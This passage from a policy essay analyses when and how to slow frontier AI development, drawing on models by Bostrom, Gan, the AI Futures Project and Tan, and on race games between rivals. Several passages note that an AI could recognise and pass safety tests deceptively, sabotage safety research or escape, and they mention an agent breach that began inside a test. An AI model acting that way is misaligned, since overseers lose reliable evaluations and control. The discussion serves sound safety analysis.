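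Speed helps in this model only if the technology eventually reached is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that it will be. As people get richer, additional consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

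This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one against pausing AI. The result applies when every technology that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates, safety improvements don't speed up with it, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. AI could resemble that example if models improve faster than researchers learn to control them.

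Step hazard also weakens the argument, because moving faster does not reduce it, and increases it if the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the newer version's concession that the safest pace is limited in that case, though still above zero as long as any state hazard remains.

### The dispute over future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, dismayed by Bostrom's paper, objects that it leaves out future generations and ignores how much living people care about them. A launch would also impose its risk on everyone, unlike heart surgery, which a patient chooses for herself. He thinks a developer should first get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses, without survey data, that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a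 chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1 percent.

Other critics complain that the premises settle the answer. If only the lifespans of living people matter, and only superintelligence can extend them greatly, a large gamble is bound to look attractive. But medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom allows for this, and calculates that if deaths from ageing were going to fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait could do less harm than a ten-year wait would now. However, he treats this case as a variation and gives no probability for it.

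Critics also point out that his model has no outcome worse than death. A failed launch might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If a very long good life and an equally long bad one were equally likely, launching would have an expected value of zero, even though nobody died. This seems to me the most damaging omission,

 because the longer lives that drive his result would make such a failure worse.

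Bostrom has replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a plausible mixture of ethical views, and thinks it worth working out what each part implies, as he did for future generations in earlier papers. He adds that governments act more on behalf of their living citizens than of all possible future people, since they spend far more on present needs than on preventing climate change. His paper also argues that people's concern for their children favours a later launch and their concern for their parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out.

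The reply about governments shows that people give the future less weight than the present, but not that they give it none. Even a moderate weight lengthens the best wait. In the r = 0.25 case, the best wait is 3.2 years if humanity's survival has no separate value, 5.8 years if it counts for as much as all the extra life that people alive today could gain, and 11.7 years if it counts for ten times as much.

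Giving the future overwhelming weight also causes problems. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that one common argument for protecting future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by the present one, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Häggström similarly worried, in a 2016 book, that politicians might take literally Bostrom's claim that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than many millions of lives.

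### Who gains from speed

The best launch date differs from person to person. At a starting risk of 20 percent and r = 0.25, a person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch, while someone with a 0.2 percent chance should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income, because extra consumption is worth more to people who have little. A policy that gives priority to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, would therefore favour an earlier launch.

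Bostrom rejects the view that years beyond about 70 add little, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that people may value late years less only when those years bring illness and loneliness, and superintelligence is supposed to cure both. Even now, many old people value the time they have left. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

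The argument depends on the benefits reaching the people it is made for. A poor person who never gets the new treatments would bear the full risk of extinction for very little in return. Self-interest is also an imperfect guide to what people want, as Bostrom recognises, since an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

### Break-even figures for a delay

For a particular pause, it is easier to calculate how much risk it must remove than to find the best launch date. If the launch risk is 20 percent, postponing superintelligence by a month is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by more than m × 0.8 / 12, where m is the annual background risk. This threshold is 0.17 percentage points if m is 0.025, and 0.05 points if m is the world's actual death rate. If only humanity's survival counts and the background risk is 0.001 a year, the threshold is 0.007 points.

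Lost output adds less than one might expect to the risk reduction needed to justify a delay. If a delay cost the United States 1 percent of one year's output, the loss would be about $850 a person. With a life valued at $10 million, cutting everyone's chance of dying by 0.0085 percentage points would justify that loss. If output stayed 1 percent lower for 40 years, the required cut would be about 0.34 points, before discounting.

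These thresholds are low, but a pause may still fail to meet them if staff have no plan for the time, because r may then be close to zero. A developer asking for a delay should therefore be able to say what work it will do and estimate how much risk that work will remove.

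## Choosing when in AI development to slow down

A developer or government that decides a delay is worthwhile still has to choose when to begin it. Suppose it can pause for only about a year before its rivals catch up. If it pauses now, it will not be able to do so later, when models are more dangerous. But waiting means accepting the danger in the meantime, and it may not recognise the right moment until it has passed.

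Several people who want AI to slow down think most of the delay should come late, but in Gan's model it is usually better to take the delay first. Part of this disagreement comes only from measuring time from different starting points, but some of it would remain even if they all used the same one.

### The case for slowing down late

Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei explains that he could not see what developers would have done with the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's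 models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

He is right that some dangers could not be studied in 2023, when no model could have done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But a pause can also give legislators and auditors time to prepare, and they did not need stronger models to begin. His argument could also justify putting off a pause forever, since the models of 2028 will presumably be far more capable than today's. He avoids that conclusion because he believes critical capabilities are close.

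Bostrom builds a similar idea into a version of his timing model. Phase 1 lasts until AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is technically ready. Phase 2 is any deliberate wait between that point and large-scale use. During Phase 1, safety researchers work on weaker systems and have to guess which lessons will carry over to AGI. In Phase 2, they can test the AGI itself in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the Phase 1 rate, and very slow progress after that because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

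An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the timing of a slowdown could matter. Suppose a launch would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone. If safety work during Phase 1 removes 10 percent of the remaining risk a year, six extra months in that phase lower the risk to about 19 percent. If safety work just after the system is ready removes 70 percent of the remaining risk a year, six extra months at that point lower it to about 11 percent.

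For a wide range of starting risks, Bostrom's best plan includes a pause of a few months to a few years at the start of Phase 2. In many cases it is also best to hurry through Phase 1. In one such case, AGI would otherwise be ready in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying depends heavily on his choice to count only people who are already alive.

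Bostrom also warns that a pause can come too early. If an early pause achieved nothing useful, people might conclude that pausing was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help.

### A policy instead of a date

A developer who fixes a launch date in advance ignores what they will learn before then, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. When AGI is ready, its risk of causing a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test. A system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time.

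Before any work, the average risk is 50 percent. By the first test, safety work has lowered it to 40 percent. If the system passes, the developer should revise the estimate to about 24 percent, and if it fails, to about 64 percent. A single crude test therefore separates two situations that call for quite different delays, whereas a fixed date would be the same in both.

The best plan in this model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Most of the expected waits are short. The tests add only modestly to expected well-being, partly because Bostrom assumes they are infrequent and insensitive. They are better at picking out terrible systems than at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also help only if the people in charge will change the launch date when a system fails, which is far from certain if they have already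 announced the date.

Bostrom's model has another weakness. In it, dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones do, but a system capable enough to be dangerous might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If the most dangerous systems were the best at passing, a run of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Time late in takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) makes a more specific case for slowing down late. It concerns takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. Takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It ends with AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

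The group wants extra time near the end of takeoff because going too fast is riskier then and because the AI systems are smarter, so they can do more useful work on alignment and on the problems of governing AI. An extra month with a system that can do a year's worth of safety research in that time is more valuable than a month with one that can barely help.

However, a very capable system that helps with safety research could also sabotage the research or escape. Gan's model measures the trade-off between the value of this help and the danger of keeping the system running.

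### How Gan values a month

Gan imagines a developer whose supply of computing doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer devotes 50 percent of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress is slow for the first year and then accelerates sharply, because computing grows and each better model speeds up the research. The developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

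Safety research again adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that scales later hazard by e^(−S). Extra computing helps with diminishing returns. If s is the share of computing devoted to safety, the monthly gain in S is

0.0861 × (0.5 + 0.5√(s / 0.05)).

When safety gets its usual 5 percent share of computing, this gives 0.0861, enough to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the developer moves its capability-research computing to safety, the share rises to 55 percent and learning becomes 2.16 times as fast. Devoting all its computing to safety would make learning only 2.74 times as fast. With no computing for safety, learning continues at half the usual speed, since staff still learn something from deployed models.

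Now suppose the developer stops improving its models for a month. Let m be the safety knowledge it gains in that month, A the total hazard that still lies ahead, and w the state hazard from running the current model while it waits. The value of the month is

mA − w.

The first part is the later danger that the new knowledge removes, and the second is the danger of standing still. At the start of takeoff, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and w is only 0.00235. A month's pause at the usual safety share is therefore worth

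0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

This would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. Gan's formulas give the following values for later dates:

| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of waiting a month (w) | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 9 | 1.304 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15.1 | 1.040 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
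| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month's pause falls slowly for a year, then sharply, and turns negative at month 15.9. After that, pausing with the usual safety share makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer spends longer with a very dangerous model and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the developer moves its capability-research computing to safety during the pause, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255 and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing to customers, the value turns negative at month 14.8.

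Saving the whole delay for the most dangerous moment therefore requires very precise timing. A pause at month 15 still helps, while one at month 17 does harm, and nobody will know in advance that takeoff will last 18 months. Pausing a few months too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing too late.

These calculations add each pause to the developer's schedule and leave the rest of the schedule unchanged. In practice, the developer's supply of computing power grows during the pause, so it could catch up afterwards.

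### Where the numbers come from

The values look more precise than the evidence allows. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, a good system of risk regulation cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan calculated the safety productivity needed for a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff to produce the same 40 percent, with computing held constant during the pause, and got 0.0861.

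The AI Futures Project was describing a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses its judgment about that system to measure a different policy, a year's pause at the beginning, though the AI Futures Project expects time late in takeoff to be worth more. He acknowledges the difference, and in his companion paper on racing developers he again calls the match a modelling assumption and the scenario illustrative.

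Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the danger much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. Someone who expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but agrees with Gan about everything else, would value the first month at about 0.009 instead of 0.117. That month would remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk, which is still more than the break-even figures in the previous section. A and w shrink in the same proportion, so the date on which pausing stops being worthwhile doesn't change, and people who disagree greatly about the level of risk can still agree about timing.

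The best time to slow down depends more on how the danger is distributed than on how large it is. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range and that the hazard divides evenly between state hazard and step hazard. Nobody has measured either proportion. If running a powerful model were much safer than building one, w would be smaller and late pauses would look better.

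### When a later start is better

In Gan's baseline, a 12-month pause at the very start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent, and no later start does better. During the pause, the developer moves its capability-research computing to safety. It then follows its original schedule a year late.

The baseline makes that result almost inevitable. Safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff, and everything learned on an early model protects every later one. Under those assumptions, waiting has no advantage. Gan therefore relaxes both, for the same 12-month pause:

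| Safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause comes first | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

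Among these four cases, waiting is clearly better only when the productivity of safety research triples and half of the early knowledge is lost. Waiting then lowers the risk by about three percentage points. Tripled productivity alone does not justify waiting. If only the knowledge is lost, waiting until month 2.1 lowers the risk by just 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to matter in practice.

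A decision-maker who doesn't know which case is true should also compare how much each mistake would raise the risk. If pausing at month 9.2 would have been best, pausing first raises the risk from 27 to 30 percent. In the baseline, waiting until month 9.2 raises it from 15 to about 24 percent, so between these two cases, starting too late is the worse mistake.

Researchers could partly test whether early knowledge survives. Anthropic's jailbreak defences suggest that only some of it does, since developers can reuse the probe method on a new model but not the trained probe. A developer could apply the safety techniques it built for last year's model to this year's and record how many still work. That wouldn't settle what happens at the end of takeoff, but it would be better than assuming that either all or half of the knowledge survives.

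A slower takeoff gives more reason to wait. If the takeoff lasts 36 months and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best starting time moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, though this improves the result by only about one percentage point. If productivity also triples, the best starting time is month 26.1 and the improvement is about six points. With constant productivity and no loss of knowledge, pausing first is still best.

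Gan also considers the possibility that safety research achieves nothing. An early pause can still help, because the developer's computing keeps growing during the pause, so the developer passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster when it resumes. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

The burst of progress after a pause could easily cancel that small benefit if faster progress makes each step more dangerous. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project worry about such a burst, known in the field as an overhang. This risk is a reason to plan how development will restart before stopping it.

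### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise that the danger in any month will never exceed a ceiling and that no new capability will arrive more than a year late. Gan asks when one plan can satisfy both conditions.

He sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The developer therefore needs at least ln 57, or about 4.05, of safety knowledge. With every chip on safety research, it gains about 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. Takeoff may last 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than

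17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

times as productive as in Gan's baseline, no plan can keep both promises, however cleverly the developer arranges its time.

Meeting that condition isn't enough, because the developer also has to build the new models. Gan proposes that the developer use all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follow the original development schedule a year late. By then its computing supply has quadrupled, so capability work that would have taken half the supply a year earlier takes only an eighth. The rest stays on safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the baseline. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists.

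Customers would receive no service until month 30, losing everything they would have gained over the first two years and 13 percent of what they would have gained over five. The five-year share is smaller because Gan expects far more computing, and better AI, in the later years. In return, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent if safety research were only just productive enough, and 2 percent at the baseline productivity.

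Better evidence about safety research would reduce the benefits that customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than the baseline, the developer could learn for 7.5 months and then give about 21 percent of its computing to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of their benefits over five years, but still about half of their benefits over two years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

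Gan assumes that computing grows at the same rate whether or not the developer has customers, which is hard to believe of a company with none for two and a half years. Investors or a government would have to keep paying for the chips. If they refused, the developer would have less computing for safety research, and the plan might fail even though it was feasible under the original calculation.

A year's pause can also greatly reduce the total risk and still leave the developer over the monthly ceiling. This happens with the pause that lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent, because the developer returns to its usual 5 percent safety share afterwards. Staying under the ceiling would take about 17 months of learning instead of 12. At full speed, the developer passes the ceiling around month 13, so a pause that starts later cannot prevent the breach.

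### Four ways to slow down

The form of a slowdown matters as well as its date, because different forms add time at different points in AI development. The AI Futures Project sets out four options for the United States and proposes starting with the simplest and working towards the hardest.

A full pause on improving frontier models could begin with almost no preparation. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The companies would keep their revenue but could not train anything new. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers would continue finding ways to run models more efficiently.

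Setting minimum shares of computing for serving customers and for safety research would let some development continue. In the group's example, at least 70 percent of computing serves customers and at least 25 percent goes to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both, so the proposal requires companies to publish the safety work. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would then pay for the research and give its competitors the results. However, companies may keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, which would make it less relevant to their real systems. The group suggests starting with a 5 percent safety share while regulators work out the rules.

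A third option would require companies to use older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the work on its successor. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, since the rule would hardly affect them if they are right. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

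Anthropic has adopted a very small version of this. According to the outline in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on November 30, proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors). As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Even over the six further generations of Claude he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks. The waits are short, as he says, but the experiment may still show whether a company can enforce such a rule on its own researchers.

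The fourth option is a cap on risk itself. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent per company per month. The group prefers this system if the government can run it well. A company could meet the limit by using a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model, instead of slowing down. But the estimates would depend on judgment, companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

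One percent is also a very high limit. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose one percent as an example of what the United States might achieve without falling behind China, so the figure should not be mistaken for a safe level.

Gan compares these forms by adjusting each one until it delays some milestone by a year. The table shows how many percentage points each form takes off the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A minus sign means the risk rises.

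| Form of slowdown | Baseline | Safety research a quarter as productive | Productivity triples during takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all computing to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Pause, research computing moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |

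A year's pause is more than four times as effective when the developer moves its research computing to safety as when it gives all its chips to customers. The fall of 54.8 points is a little smaller than the 60 points above because here the developer returns to full-scale capability research after the pause. A full pause that sends every chip to customers is easy to enforce and protects revenue, but it gives up most of the benefit a delay could bring.

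The AI Futures Project criticises minimum shares for adding most of their extra time early in takeoff. In Gan's baseline that is an advantage, because early safety knowledge makes every later stage safer. The hazard cap and the rule on older models add their time late, when just running the current model is dangerous. If safety research is weak, a developer under the cap must advance slowly for many extra months, so the total danger can be higher even though the danger in each month is lower.

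If the productivity of late safety research triples, the ranking changes and the cap does slightly better than minimum shares. If safety research improves with the total amount of computing it receives, and not only with its share, the cap does best and cuts the risk by 73.7 points. The AI Futures Project's preference for a cap is therefore reasonable if it is right about how useful advanced AI will be for safety, but minimum shares are a much safer choice if it is wrong.

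The comparison slightly understates the cap's merits because Gan's version makes the developer slow down only when it reaches the limit. Real assessors could insist on more safety research months earlier, or on withdrawing a dangerous model, which would lower the hazard of waiting.

### Early in takeoff, late by today's calendar

Gan's advice to pause first and Amodei's apparently opposite view of 2023 concern different stages of AI development. Gan's month zero is the arrival of the Automated Coder, for which members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030. A pause in 2023 would have come four to seven years before month zero, so Gan's model has no bearing on whether it would have helped.

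It is harder to tell when Bostrom would slow down, because he declines to define AGI precisely. If AGI is ready near the beginning of Gan's takeoff, he and Gan recommend nearly the same thing. If it is ready only near the end, Bostrom would hurry through the months that Gan considers the best time to learn.

They would then disagree mainly about when AI can do harm. In Bostrom's model, AI itself endangers people only at launch, so a developer can hold a finished system for a year without any danger from it. In Gan's model, danger builds up throughout takeoff, including while the developer waits. The Hugging Face breach supports Gan's model on this point, because it began inside a test. A developer that could reliably contain its strongest system would have a much better case for waiting until that system exists to slow down.

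Gan and the AI Futures Project measure time the same way, so comparing dates cannot resolve their disagreement, which depends on how much more productive safety research becomes during takeoff and how much early knowledge survives.

Gan's model and Bostrom's phases leave open whether to start slowing down today. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was confident that a sharp slowdown would be good once the Automated Coder arrived, but its members disagreed about whether slowing down immediately was clearly good, only weakly good, or neutral. They all wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately so that governments and companies could learn how to run a stricter one. They also worried that a government that planned to slow down later might change its mind.

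By December the group's position had hardened. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that AI research and development should be paused as soon as possible and the time used to seek an international agreement. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, not one or two. An early pause that leads to an agreement could create more time than it uses. If the attempt failed, though, the country would have used some of its limited delay before the period when, in Gan's model, delay is most valuable.

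A problem with waiting for the Automated Coder is that people may not agree it has arrived. The AI Futures Project fears that more dangerous milestones could pass before they agree. In Gan's baseline, a year's pause with research computing moved to safety leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it begins at month zero. The chance rises to about 31 percent if argument over whether takeoff has started delays the pause by a year, and to about 50 percent if it delays the pause by 15 months.

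## Allowing for rivals who do not slow down

A delay can be worthwhile for the world but not for the developer that makes it. Suppose three equally advanced companies each add one percentage point a month to the chance of a catastrophe. If all three stop for a month, they avoid adding about three points. If only one stops, it avoids adding one point and loses ground to the other two. A developer's lead also limits how long it can stop, as in Gan's model.

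The same problem recurs between countries. Tim Higgins of the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*, called Anthropic's position a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Anthropic falls behind OpenAI if it slows alone, and the United States probably falls behind China if every American company slows.

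### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

The finance scholar Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equal players racing to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, which changes unpredictably until one of them deploys. Deployment costs I. The chance that the AGI is safe is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research works. If the AGI isn't safe, both players lose D. If it is, the runner-up gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The player who deploys first can expect

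(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the runner-up can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player is first or second, so it does not affect which position the player prefers. Being first is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 200 and the runner-up gets nothing. Being first is better than being second once the prize exceeds 12.5. But the first mover doesn't break even until the prize reaches 62.5, because it also bears an expected loss of 40 from catastrophe. Between those values, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both players race at an expected loss. With a prize of 50, for example, the first mover expects to lose 10 and the runner-up 40, so each would rather be first.

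Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't remove the incentive to race, because the expected losses become 370 and 400 and being first is still better by 30. The range in which both race at a loss now runs from 12.5 to 512.5. Under nuclear deterrence, a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to avoid the war, but holding back in Tan's race gives no protection from the rival's mistake.

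Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. If a developer thinks its AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × 200 = 20 to it. It would then rather launch first than let the rival do so, even if the prize were worthless. This extra incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers most worried about catastrophe may be the ones who rush most. Each developer may believe that its own AGI is the safer one, though they can't both be right.

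### Making the first mover pay

Liability restores a reason to wait if it falls only on the player who deploys. Tan adds a private penalty to the first mover's losses, which no longer cancel. With a winner-takes-all prize, the value at which it pays to go first becomes

(I + (1 − π) × penalty) / π.

A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize was worth 112.5. A penalty of 400, twice each player's loss, makes the first mover wait for the same value. A smaller penalty still helps. For example, a penalty of 200 raises the first mover's threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

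Nobody could collect such a penalty after an extinction, and few companies could pay it after a lesser disaster. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deposit could be smaller than the penalty, because a certain loss of 80 deters as much as a one in five chance of losing 400. Tan's formula doesn't reflect this. But no company could deposit enough to cover human extinction, and Tan accepts that the rule suits survivable disasters better.

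A large penalty also does not reduce the prize, so a government that expects the winner to dominate might accept the penalty. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the runner-up 44 percent of the prize would make both players wait for the planner's value of 112.5. With an equal split, neither would ever rush to be first.

Both remedies need someone with power over all the players. If only American developers faced the penalty, a foreign rival would still go first at 12.5. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary broker in place of such an authority. The broker would arrange for AI companies to share computing power, data and some discoveries, and would charge a fee on each deal equal to the expected harm from the faster progress that the deal caused. The fees would pay for safety research, which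 under the paper's assumptions eventually closes the suicide region.

I doubt companies would sign up, because the fee rises with the size of the catastrophe. In the same example, suppose that reaching π = 0.8 took five years of research, the prize grows by 10 percent a year, and a deal raises the prize's value to each company from 50 to 55. Kapelko's formula sets the fee at about 26, but the deal is worth only 10 to the two companies together. Kapelko also proves that the plan can backfire. If too much of the funded research makes AI more capable as well as safer, arranging more deals won't fix the problem.

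### Whether the rival will really move

Tan compares going first with going second. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that nobody goes, because he is modelling a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration for granted. With a prize of 50, two players who both wait lose nothing for now, which is better than losing 10, and their safety research continues. A player who trusted its rival to wait should therefore wait too, and the size of the catastrophe is a strong reason to do so. Tan's result is best read as a warning about what happens once rivals no longer trust each other to wait.

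Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the missing case. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore gains

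(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither gains by breaking away from mutual restraint, so safe cooperation is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country whose rival is already accelerating bears c either way. That is Tan's cancellation again, but here it applies only after somebody has started to race.

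The outcome therefore depends on what each country believes about the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest a trust dilemma for a similar reason. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it also raises the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the version where c is 10, restraint can still be stable if it earns more in the meantime than breaking away would. It has to earn at least 0.67 more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 6 more if the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, which is a reason to seek an agreement early even if most of the slowdown should come later. Restraint may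 rarely earn that much more, but the threat of retaliation can also hold an agreement together. In that case, if AGI is distant enough, both sides only need to earn more by restraining themselves than by racing each other.

Several of Tan's other assumptions make the race look more hopeless than it is. Tan's model gives the runner-up nothing, but in today's market the runner-up gets something. If it gets a 30 percent share, the value at which going first is worthwhile rises from 12.5 to about 31. The model also has a single deployment date, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from failures in between. Some of the damage from those failures falls on the developer responsible, so it doesn't cancel completely. Having more than two players doesn't make the race less hopeless, because the shared loss cancels between every pair.

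Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race unless it changes what the players stand to gain or lose. The Hugging Face breach only partly supports this. OpenAI halted some of its training afterwards, but most of the industry carried on. A warning can also affect the decision by lowering a developer's confidence that its AGI would be safe. If this confidence, π, falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which going first is worthwhile rises from 12.5 to 20.

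Verification is harder to judge. A leader who can see that its rival is far behind has no need to rush, but a trailing player who learns that the leader is about to launch may hurry out an unsafe system. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a related problem, in which teams give up safety for speed. The danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them, and more knowledge of one another's abilities. However, the teams in this model have no agreement to enforce. Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential to an agreement, since nobody can punish cheating that they cannot detect. Tan's suggestion of combining verification with a shared prize answers both concerns, because cheating can be detected and the trailing player has less reason to rush.

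### How long the lead is

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The catch-up time is longer than the gap because China now progresses partly by copying. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If the gap is six months and would take a year to close, China's progress must be about half as fast without new American advances to copy.

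The best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, are close behind the best closed American ones. A Mozilla report put the gap at 4.4 months in September, according to Mint's *America versus China*. That figure measures the current performance gap, not how long a follower would need to close it if the leaders stopped.

President Trump expects a slowdown to let China catch up rapidly, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The AI Futures Project replies that a slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. It adds that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China could steal a superhuman model almost as soon as it existed. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might produce a larger lead later.

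The dispute is partly about how much of China's progress comes from copying the United States. If copying matters little, a United States that halts has four to eight months before China catches up, rather than a year. Nobody has tested this, and OpenAI's halts were too short to test it. The security argument depends less on the answer, but it holds only if the developer uses the pause to improve its security. If its weights remain easy to steal, the company loses time without protecting its lead.

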